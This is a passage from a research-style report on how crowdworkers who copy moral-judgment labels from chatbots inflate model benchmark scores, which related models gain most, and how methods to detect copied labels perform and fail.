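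*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) also describes automated survey-takers as rare on most platforms. Other researchers have attributed this to the cost of running them, since surveys pay little. Rilla and colleagues argue that the cost is falling fast enough to make current rates a poor guide to the future. Xu and Malkin saw no automated survey-takers in their survey, but they collected their data before such tools were widely available.

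### Low, middle and high values

A contamination rate of 0.05 is a cautious low value for a study with clicked answers on a well-screened platform. It is ten times the rate that the ChatGPT histories suggest, which allows for other chatbots, workers who hid their use, and growth in chatbot use since then.

A middle value of 0.10 is slightly more than the 8% of Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged. c would be this high only if nearly all of those participants also took their clicked answers from a model, or if fewer did but labeled more than their share of the items. The available evidence suggests a lower rate on Prolific, so 0.10 is not a best guess for that platform.

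The high value, 0.30, is close to the estimates for summaries on Prolific in 2023, but nothing suggests that Prolific workers copy clicked answers that often. That rate is possible on Mechanical Turk, because only just over a third of the participants flagged there would need to take their clicked answers from a model.

A rate of 0.45 is an extreme case. It is near the top of the 2023 estimate for Mechanical Turk and equals the copying and pasting rate in the Max Planck pilot, so using it gives the inflation one would calculate by mistaking these figures for contamination rates.

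### Items on which people mostly agree

The other input is the difference between model–model agreement, a(M,G), and true agreement, a(M,H). For fairly clear moral questions, the best figures come from Machidon and colleagues' 500 scenarios. The three leading models, each from a different developer, matched the human majority on 88.3–88.9% of the scenarios (88.6% on average) but matched each other on 91.2%.

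Suppose 30% of the final reference labels had secretly come from one of these models. The inflation for a model from another developer would be 0.30 × (0.912 − 0.886), or about 0.8 percentage points. If the tested model were the contaminating model itself and always answered the same way, a(M,G) would be 1 and the inflation would be 3.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. Few researchers would change their conclusions over 0.8 points, but 3.5 points could reorder the three models, which are only 0.6 points apart.

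The inflation is small because the models rarely depart from the human majority, but when they do, they often depart together. Every item has two possible answers, so the published agreements imply that an average pair of these models both depart from the majority on about 35 of the 500 items. If their departures were unrelated, they would do so on only six or seven. Contamination raises the score because the models share more than half of their departures, about 61%.

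These estimates have a fairly wide margin of error. With 500 items, the 2.6-point difference between the two agreements is uncertain by roughly two points either way. For a model from another developer, the inflation at c = 0.30 could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

The possible gain also varies across areas of moral judgment, which the overall average doesn't show. Claude matched the human majority on 93.9% of the items about duties and excuses, so a copy of Claude could gain at most 1.8 points there at c = 0.30. On the justice items it matched only 82.0%, and a copy could gain 5.4 points. Scores can rise more for weaker models. Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google, matched people on only 50.5% of the items about which of two outcomes is better. If workers had copied 30% of those labels from Gemma 12B itself, its score would have risen by almost 15 points.

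In practice, three workers label each item, and the majority label becomes the reference. The annotators' pairwise agreement of 88.1% implies that they were unanimous on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the other 18%. If each label has an independent 30% chance of coming from the contaminating model, and that model disagrees with the original majority, the reference label changes 22% of the time when the vote was unanimous and 51% of the time when it was two to one. The second figure is higher because one label already matches the model's answer.

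The vote could make the inflation smaller or larger than 0.8 points. It would be about 0.6 points if the model disagreed with people only on unanimous items, and 1.3 if it disagreed only on split items. For an identical model, the range is about 2.5 to 6 points. The split-item case is probably closer to the truth, because models tend to disagree with a majority more often where people also disagree with each other.

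The 500 items may also be clearer than most moral questions are to the general public. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group would probably have agreed less.

### Items on which people are divided

On a yes/no question, the highest true agreement a model can reach on single labels equals the share of people who hold the majority view, whether that is 95%, 75% or 50%. At an even split, every model's true agreement is 50%. Model–model agreement has no such limit, because two models can both favour the same answer when people are divided.

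Russo and colleagues collected an average of about 32 human judgments on each Reddit dilemma and asked each of ten models for the same number. When people were evenly split on a dilemma, models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". On these dilemmas, the gap between the GPT models' share of "acceptable" answers and people's reached about 0.34.

Russo and colleagues don't report how often two models agreed, but their figures allow an estimate. If people split 50–50 and the model's share differs by 0.34, the model gives one answer 84% of the time and the other 16%. Two separate answers from that model then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). If the difference varies between dilemmas, the average agreement is higher, up to 84% if the model is unanimous on some dilemmas and evenly split on the rest.

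The same calculation works for agreement between different models, because Russo and colleagues also tested a panel that drew its answers from all the models. On the most divided dilemmas, the panel's share of "acceptable" answers differed from people's by about 0.30. Two answers drawn from the panel would therefore agree 68% to 80% of the time, and most such pairs come from different models. The midpoint, 74%, is a reasonable estimate of a(M,G) for models from different developers. It is close to the 73% agreement that Nakamura and colleagues found between models when classifying texts on which three people had split two to one.

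With a(M,H) at 0.50 and a(M,G) at 0.74, a contamination rate of 0.30 inflates the score by 7.2 points. Using the ends of the range instead of the middle gives 5.4 and 9 points. A tested model identical to the contaminating one would gain 7 to 10 points if both vary their answers as the GPT models did, and 15 points if both always give the same answer.

Contamination would also hide part of the disagreement between the model and people. Suppose people are evenly divided on a dilemma, but 30% of the labels attributed to them come from a model that answers "acceptable" 84% of the time. The share of "acceptable" labels would rise from 50% to 60%, about 30% of the way to the model's share, and the gap between the two would shrink from 0.34 to 0.24. A researcher might conclude that the model had come closer to representing divided opinion, although neither the model's answers nor people's views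 had changed.

These dilemmas came from posts published in 2024, and the models included GPT-4o-mini and o1. Newer models may agree with each other more or less often. The human judgments were comments by Reddit users rather than labels from paid workers, so the calculation shows what would happen if a paid survey produced the same pattern of disagreement.

### The estimated inflation

The table gives the inflation in percentage points, calculated with the simple formula, which assumes that copied labels fall on items at random. "Clear" items are those of Machidon and colleagues, scored against the majority label. "Contested" items are yes/no questions on which people split evenly, scored against single labels. All four contamination rates are assumptions. The rows for an identical model are upper limits because they assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

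| Items | Tested model | a(M,H) | a(M,G) | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.30 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | From another developer | 0.886 (measured) | 0.912 (measured) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Clear | Identical to the contaminating model | 0.886 (measured) | 1 (assumed) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Contested | From another developer | 0.50 (follows from the even split) | 0.74 (inferred from the panel) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
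| Contested | Identical to the contaminating model | 0.50 (follows from the even split) | 1 (assumed) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Most benchmarks contain both clear and contested items. If 80% of the items are clear and c is 0.10 for both kinds, a model from another developer gains about 0.7 points overall. But Gordon and colleagues found signs that people use models particularly for open-ended or difficult questions. If workers copied 5% of the labels on clear items and 30% of those on contested ones, c would still be 0.10 overall, but the inflation would more than double, to about 1.5 points.

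Within the table, the inflation depends most on the difference between the two agreements, which is about 19 times as large in the bottom row as in the top one, while the contamination rate grows only ninefold from left to right. Much of that range comes from the choice of items, since switching from clear to contested items multiplies the inflation by about nine for a model from another developer. The contamination rate is less certain than the difference, however. If it is near 0.005, as the ChatGPT histories suggest for clicked answers on Prolific, even an identical model tested only on contested items would gain just a quarter of a point.

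## Why models related to the contaminating model gain most

On contested items, a copy of the contaminating model, G, gains about twice as much as a model from another developer. Most models that researchers test fall between these two cases, such as a smaller model from G's developer, a later version of G, or a model that another company trained partly on G's answers.

For yes/no questions, the inflation is c · e · (2s − 1), where c is the contamination rate, e is the rate at which G departs from people, and s is the fraction of those departures that the tested model shares. Only s can differ between models scored against the same reference, so the difference in inflation between two models is 2 · c · e times the difference in s.

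This comparison is fair only between models with equal true agreement, because a poor model shares many of G's departures by chance. If a model's departures from people are unrelated to G's, s equals the share of items on which the model departs, such as 0.45 for a poor model and 0.20 for a better one. With c and e both at 0.30, contamination lowers the poorer model's score by 0.9 points and the better model's by 5.4. At equal true agreement, a higher s means that the model resembles G in particular.

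A shared training history is a reason to expect a high s, and a stronger reason for some kinds of related models than for others. The formula itself has no term for a model's company or training history.

### How models come to share departures

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. They then train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and finally adjust it toward answers that people or other models rate highly. Two models can share any of these stages.

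Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so pretraining makes even unrelated models alike. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measured political stances in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a version from each training stage. The stances leaned the same way at every stage and differed only in strength. Base models trained on other text collections also leaned in mostly similar directions, with one exception.

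Models built on the same base model start later training with the same tendencies in how they answer. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", then repeated the test on open models at each stage of training. The largest OLMo model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages changed little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all, but the base model already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of the categories, so fine-tuning mostly made it give an answer it already favored.

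Models built on the same base can still give different answers. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share a base, but their usual answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Parikh attributes the difference to their later training.

Models from different companies can be related if one was trained on the other's outputs. Writing thousands of example answers by hand is expensive, so developers often have a strong model write them. The new model then learns that model's habits along with its answers. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

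A company may use later training to steer all its models toward the same idea of a good answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that small and large models from one family use a similar moral vocabulary when they explain their judgments, and attributes this to training on rated answers. This is only indirect evidence that the models would choose the same labels, because they can use the same words and still reach different verdicts.

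### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Shared departures are easiest to measure where there is an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions just by being right.

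When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected at random.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement when the others stay the same:

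| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row combines three of the published coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, being related matters somewhat more than accuracy. On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company. The Helm result is the main evidence against a large family advantage, because it suggests the best models make similar mistakes whoever built them.

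Some pairs of models were much more similar than their developers' names would suggest. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection. The rate was 97% for a Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model from which it was probably built. A researcher who identified related models by developer would have missed the Google and Writer pair.

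Kim and colleagues also scored the models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones, which is equivalent to a contamination rate of 1. Using a model as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the key, especially its relatives, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. A weaker model gets credit for every mistake it shares with the key, while a stronger model loses a point whenever it is right and the key is wrong. The same would happen with moral labels. If G predicts people's judgments poorly, a model that matches people much better will lose points on the labels G supplied.

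The 60% figure doesn't apply to yes/no questions, where two models that both differ from the person always agree. On questions with more options, agreement also depends on which wrong answer each model chooses, but the effect of coming from the same company can be tiny. Suppose a related model and an unrelated one both differ from people on 60% of the items where G does, and the related model is 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose G's answer in those cases. With c and e at 0.30, the related model gains about 0.1 points more. If it is 14.2 points more likely, which is the combined figure for company and architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it gains about 0.8 points more.

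The study's closest task to a moral survey is rating how well résumés fit job descriptions, which has no strict right answer. Twenty models rated the pairs, and the researchers rated 450 of them by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Sharing a company added 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Some of the correlation arises because both models are compared with the same human rating, so if the rater was unusually strict about one résumé, both models look too generous. But this would also happen with moral labels.

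Two smaller studies of exam questions support parts of this picture. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models and found that every pair shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most of Meta's Llama models another, but one Llama 3 model did not resemble any other model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67%, 71% or 50% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27–38% expected from how often each model picked each letter. Each figure rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the lowest could be due to chance, but the results suggest that models from different companies share mistakes.

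### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how models judge the writing of other models related to them to different degrees. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train a separate copy of a small base model, which they call a student. Two students then answered the same test questions, and the models that had supplied the training answers judged which student had done better.

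Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favor the student that learned from the judge itself or from one of its relatives. To measure it, Li and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts on the same student. If W(A,A) is the share of comparisons that judge A awards to its own student, and W(A,B) is the share that judge B awards to A's student, then A's bias is:

[W(A,A) − average] / average, where average = [W(A,A) + W(A,B)] / 2

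The preference leakage score is the mean of judge A's and judge B's biases. Suppose each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other judge's student in 40%. Each student's average win rate across the two judges is then 50%. Each judge's 60% for its own student is 20% higher than that average, so both biases are 20%, and so is the score.

They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the student's training answers:

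| Relation | Score | Share awarded to the related student, if the two students are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% | 60% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

In the inheritance cases, a student of the judge wrote answers, and the researchers trained a new student on them. The bias was almost as strong after this second step. It was slightly stronger when the answers were to new instructions, whereas one would expect it to be weaker if the effect simply faded with distance. When GPT-4o was the writer, GPT-4 Turbo was the judge from the same series and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge from a different one. Descent through training data therefore mattered far more than a shared company name alone.

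All five scores come from one small base model, Mistral 7B, and one pair of companies, OpenAI and Google. The judges in the last row were older and weaker than the others, so their verdicts may have been less consistent overall. That would lower the score even if relatedness had just as large an effect.

The size of these scores can't be used to estimate inflation, because the experiment measured which pieces of writing judges preferred, and much of that preference is for style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A clicked label such as "acceptable" has no style, so this part of the bias doesn't apply to a survey of moral opinion. But the bias was larger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and moral questions are subjective.

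Leakage also depended on which companies' models were compared. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none, at −0.1% with one base model and 1.7% with another. The two judges awarded nearly the same shares to each student. The score doesn't distinguish between students that wrote alike and judges that had similar preferences, but in either case, two models from different companies behaved much like closely related models.

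### Whether families differ in their moral answers

Companies could train their models toward different values even if the models give the same correct answers to exam questions. Broad comparisons suggest that the differences in values are small. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had 66 models from 27 families fill in a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose candidates, and all of them came out center-left.

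Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found similar uniformity in moral choices. They gave models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions. Each action represented one of the moral foundations that some psychologists use to describe people's values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, so some of the uniformity may come from how it presented the options. Similar totals also don't prove that the models agree, because two models could each choose care on 40% of the dilemmas but on different ones.

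*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a different test and found clear differences between companies. Kirgis had 21 models read 116 short descriptions of behavior, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and rate how wrong each was on a scale from 0 to 4. He then compared the ratings with those from a survey of American adults. Models from the same company tended to cluster, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 stood furthest apart, partly because they rated disloyalty as less serious. The study is small, and Kirgis says it can't identify which stage of training caused the differences.

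Both findings can be true. Compared with the American adults, most models in Kirgis's study rated violations of care and fairness as more serious and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, so almost any model would gain from G's labels on those items. The size of this difference varied by company, which could give G's relatives an additional gain. Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models from the same company were usually further from the human ratings. If this is still true of newer models, contamination could hide a larger gap between model and human ratings in the most capable models than in small ones.

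Contamination inflates a model's measured agreement with people according to how often the model matches the contaminating model on individual items. Related models have limited room to match it more often than unrelated ones do. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five leading models from different families. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, pairs of models agreed 54% of the time on average, so their overall agreement was about 90%, close to what Machidon and colleagues found for three leading models on the ETHICS scenarios. A perfect copy of the contaminating model would therefore match it only about ten percentage points more often than an unrelated model does. At a contamination rate of 0.10, the copy's measured agreement with people would rise by at most one point more than the unrelated model's.

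When the models reasoned before answering, agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios rose to 67%. This may mean that reasoning makes models from different families more alike. But these scenarios were chosen because the models had disagreed on them, so a second set of answers would probably show somewhat more agreement by chance.

Studies that compare model families directly are divided. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), models chose between pairs of values. The reliable differences were between families, while those among Anthropic's models were small. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet first seemed to disagree on seven items, but on only two after the researchers set aside near-ties. According to the paper, such counts are unreliable because some models keep choosing the same position in the list, whichever answer is there.

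*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 Swedish political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had closely related positions, though different companies built them. Grok was the most distinct. For example, it leaned against introducing a third legal gender (−0.46), while the other five averaged 0.83 in favor. If workers had copied their answers from one of these models, the choice of model would greatly affect Grok's agreement with those answers but have little effect on that of most of the others.

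Other studies found no family effect. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared how models rank values such as fairness and performance, and concluded that a model's family, size and release order are not enough to predict its ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested an informal observation that judges from the same company agree more, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether the helper in a support conversation had followed certain rules. Agreement (kappa) was only 0.005 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies, and the plausible range included zero.

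That study has only three same-company pairs, and each combines models of different sizes or generations, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. There is also more often a correct way to apply its rules than to resolve a moral dilemma. Still, its result is consistent with the experiment by Li and colleagues, which found little leakage between different model series. A company's models seem to have a clear advantage only when they are close versions of the model that workers copied from.

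Models in the same wider family can resemble each other only weakly when no answer is correct, as in Parikh's one-word questions. Most models give the same common answers, so relatives are recognizable mainly when they share a rare one. The closest match was a relative for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from how often each model gives unusual answers. But no single pair's similarity was distinguishable from chance, and some siblings differed consistently. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda all eight times, while the usual answer among the models was cheddar.

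### When contamination reverses a ranking

Contamination can change which of two models scores higher when one is closer to people and the other is closer to G. This matters even to a researcher who only needs the models in the right order and doesn't care if all the scores are too high.

Suppose an unrelated model leads by d on true agreement, and a relative leads by g on agreement with G. The unrelated model keeps its lead on the share 1 − c of the labels that people wrote, and the relative has its own lead on the share c that G wrote. The relative ranks first when c · g is greater than (1 − c) · d, which means:

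c > d / (d + g)

Suppose the unrelated model matches people on 72% of items and G on 85%, while the relative matches people on 70% and G on 95%. Then d is 0.02, g is 0.10, and the relative scores higher when c exceeds 0.17. The unrelated model leads by 73.3% to 72.5% at c = 0.10, but the relative leads by 77.5% to 75.9% at c = 0.30.

The table shows the contamination rate above which the relative overtakes:

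| Unrelated model's true lead, d | g = 2 points | g = 5 points | g = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 point | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When g is ten points, a contamination rate of 0.05 can reverse a lead of about half a point, and a rate of 0.30 can reverse a lead of 4.3 points. ChatGPT histories suggest a rate of 0.005 for clicked answers on Prolific, which could reverse a lead of at most 0.05 points. No benchmark of ordinary size can measure a difference that small, so the ranking would be uncertain even without contamination.

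The same is true of the three leading models in the study by Machidon and colleagues. The lowest-scoring of the three was 0.6 points behind the first, and it would have taken first place if workers had copied from it at a contamination rate of about 0.06. But with 500 scenarios, a lead of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance even if people had written every label.

Which items workers copy on affects rankings as well as scores. If they copy mostly on hard items, the threshold becomes d divided by the sum of the two leads on the items they copy. Suppose that on those items the unrelated model leads the relative by four points instead of two, and the relative leads on agreement with G by twenty points instead of ten. The order then reverses at a copying rate of about 0.08 instead of 0.17.

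A model that resembles people more than it resembles other models can lose the most from contamination. Suppose a model matches people on 80% of items but matches G on only 70%. At c = 0.30, it scores 77.0%, just below the 77.5% of a close relative of G that matches people on only 70%, so its true lead of ten points disappears. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect on factual questions when a weaker model's answers served as the key for stronger models.

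### Which models gain from the assistants workers use

If most copied labels come from ChatGPT, OpenAI's models should gain most. But the studies of covert use can't establish that most do, because they mainly looked for ChatGPT. Workers who used Claude, Gemini or another assistant would have gone uncounted or been harder to recognize.

The advantage depends on a model's version as well as its developer. In mid-2023, workers with a free ChatGPT account mostly got answers from GPT-3.5. In Kirgis's study, that model fell outside the cluster formed by later OpenAI models. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little preference for student models trained on the output of their companies' newer models. Labels copied in 2023 would therefore probably give OpenAI's current models little advantage over their competitors. The advantage is probably larger when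 a researcher collects labels and tests models in the same month, because workers may then be copying from the model being tested.

Models from other companies can gain too if their developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers. Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard where GPT-4 was the judge, with rankings on a leaderboard where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With so few models, this only suggests that a judge's advantage can extend to models from outside its own company.

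When workers use several assistants, the families' advantages partly cancel while the inflation that all models share remains. Suppose that workers copy 30% of the labels, 18 points from assistant A and 12 from assistant B. As in the running example, each tested model matches people on 70% of items, a close relative on 95% and an unrelated model on 85%:

| Tested model | Gain from A's labels | Gain from B's labels | Total inflation |
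|---|---|---|---|
| Relative of A | 4.5 points | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Relative of B | 2.7 points | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Related to neither | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |

A's relative is now 0.6 points ahead of B's, compared with three points if all the copied labels had come from A. With an equal split, the two relatives would gain the same amount. The model related to neither gains 4.5 points whatever the split.

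Parikh's census shows something similar with real answers. It scores how unusual each model's answers are compared with the pooled answers of all the others. Removing each model's relatives from its comparison pool hardly changed the ranking. The effect was mainly in the GPT family, which supplied 16 of the 105 models. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th most unusual to 17th, so its relatives had made it look somewhat more conventional than it was. The effect was limited because they supplied only about a seventh of the pool and most of the other models gave the same common answers.

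## How to tell circular agreement from real agreement

A model that matches 77.5% of the labels in a human reference may match people on 77.5% of items. It may also match people on only 70%, as in the running example, and score higher because a closely related model supplied 30% of the labels.

The model suspected of writing some of the labels, G, can get the same agreement score whether or not it wrote any. If G matches people on 70% of items and wrote 30% of the labels, it scores 79% (0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1), but a model that predicts people well could also score 79% on labels written entirely by people. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check which workers gave the matching answers and on which items.

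### What agreement is worth when the sources are related

Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if each reached its answer independently. Research on panels of model judges shows how much evidence disappears when they did not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompts) choose the better of two chatbot answers, using pairs with a trusted verdict. The judges' errors correlated at about 0.21 on average. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

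independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

The result for ten judges is about 3.5. If ten workers all copied the same answers from one model, ρ would be 1 and they would count as a single source.

Model judges from different companies can be just as redundant. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Most items were fairly ambiguous, and each had labels from 100 people. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine contradicted the human majority on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

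Both studies needed trusted answers to identify errors. Kuai and colleagues explain that agreement alone doesn't show whether two models are independent, because good models converge on correct answers anyway. Shared mistakes are more informative, especially on easy questions that both models should have answered correctly. In their tests, a measure based on such mistakes predicted which models a judge would approve too readily (a correlation of 0.51), while the plain correlation between the models' answers barely predicted this (0.06).

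A moral survey has no trusted answers, so a researcher can't count mistakes. The other workers' labels can partly take their place.

### Comparing workers while holding the model's answers fixed

Zhang and colleagues developed a method for multiple-choice labels that needs no answer key. It tests whether a worker agrees with other workers beyond what a model's answers would predict. For yes/no questions, it works like this:

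1. The researcher asks a model the same questions that the workers answered.
2. The researcher sorts the questions into two piles according to the model's answer.
3. Within each pile, the researcher calculates how often a worker and a randomly chosen colleague give the same answer to the same question.
4. The researcher subtracts how often their answers match when they come from different questions in that pile.
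5. The worker's score is the average over the piles, weighted by how many questions each contains.

Among questions to which the model gave the same answer, that answer can't explain why two workers agree more on the same question than on different ones. Subtracting their rate of agreement on different questions from their rate on the same question also removes agreement that arises only because both workers say "acceptable" most of the time.

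In this example, a model calls ten scenarios "acceptable". Ana and Ben judge them honestly. Each finds six acceptable and four unacceptable, and they agree on eight of the ten. Carl and Dana copy the model, so both answer "acceptable" every time.

| Pair | Matches on the same scenario | Matches on different scenarios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Carl and Ben | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
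| Carl and Dana | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The 0.52 is the chance that two answers match when each is "acceptable" 60% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Carl and Dana would be the best pair by plain agreement, but the researcher could have got everything in their answers from the model.

When there are more than two possible answers, the method first estimates from the data which answers tend to occur together, then counts those as agreeing. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 might count as agreement.

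### How well the method finds cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two real sets of labels. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments about political news was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, workers and experts recruited on Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers and rated which was better on a five-point scale, with four ratings per pair.

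Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, if any, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the workers copied every answer from a model, up to another 20% answered at random, and up to another 20% gave the most common label on 90% of the questions. The researchers then checked whether the cheaters scored lower than the other workers.

They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results on the chatbot comparisons when the copiers used GPT-4:

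| Method | Average AUC | AUC exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement with other workers | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on answers that differ from the model's | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Dawid–Skene, which estimates each worker's error rates | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement with the model's answers held fixed | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst trials, the other four methods ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not. Copiers agree closely with one another, so a method that scores workers by agreement can rank them highest.

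The new method's advantage was much smaller on the social media comments. With GPT-4 copiers, its AUCs were 0.85, 0.94 and 0.91 for the three kinds of label, only one or two hundredths above the best alternative. On the chatbot comparisons, Dawid–Skene did better than the new method when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or Phi, a small Microsoft model (0.97 against 0.93). The new method's main strength is that it never failed badly. Across the 20 combinations of label type and copied model, its average AUC never fell below 0.78, while each of the others fell below 0.70 at least once.

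An AUC of 0.85 still leaves many mistakes. If the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that excludes 10% of the honest workers catches about 57% of the cheaters. Among 1,000 workers of whom 50 cheat, the researcher would exclude 95 honest workers and about 29 cheaters. The AUC also reflects how well the scores detect random clickers, whose answers don't favor any model.

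### Where the method fails

The method works best when the researcher asks the same model that the workers copied. If Carl copied from a different one, his answers would vary within each pile and could still match Ben's on the same scenarios, because the two models sort the scenarios differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each worker's score separately with each model that workers might have used and keeping the lowest. This worked when simulated copiers chose between two models and the researcher had answers from both, but it can't help if workers used a model that isn't on the researcher's list.

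Asking the right model doesn't remove all of the copiers' agreement either, because a model may answer differently each time. On the chatbot comparisons, two sets of GPT-4 answers remained more closely associated than two people's answers (0.256 against 0.225, where 0 means no association), even after the researchers held a third set fixed. This violates a condition of the method's mathematical guarantee. The method still reached an AUC of 0.85 here, probably because it compared most copiers with honest workers, but it could fail if most workers copied.

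The simulated copiers also took every answer from a model, which makes them easier to find than people who copy now and then. If Ana copied a tenth of her answers at random, her expected score against Ben would fall only from 0.28 to about 0.25, a difference that could easily be lost in random variation. Sehgal and colleagues found that most workers who use ChatGPT do so only occasionally. Among the Prolific workers whose ChatGPT histories they examined, 68% had used it for a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it in 2% or more of their submissions.

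Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which people outscore honest workers by combining their own judgment with a model's, though the researchers consider such elaborate cheating unrealistic.

Honest workers can score low too. Suppose Eve reads all ten scenarios carefully and finds every one acceptable. Her labels match Carl's, so she also scores zero, and no method that uses only the labels could tell them apart. An honest worker whose moral views differ from most people's may score low because she rarely agrees with her colleagues. The method treats workers as interchangeable, which is more reasonable for spotting offensive comments than for judging whether eating meat is wrong.

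Copying from models might be easier to detect in a survey that asks about harm, fairness and intent than in one that asks only whether an act is acceptable. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish human from model judgments using only the scores. Given four judgments at a time, one program reached an AUC above 0.99 when each judgment had several scores, such as separate ratings for novelty and soundness, but only 0.57 to 0.65 when each had one. Training such a program requires some labels that are known to have come from people.

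### Why removing workers who resemble a model creates the opposite error

A simpler approach is to drop every worker whose answers look too much like a model's. This removes copiers, but also honest workers who really agree with the model.

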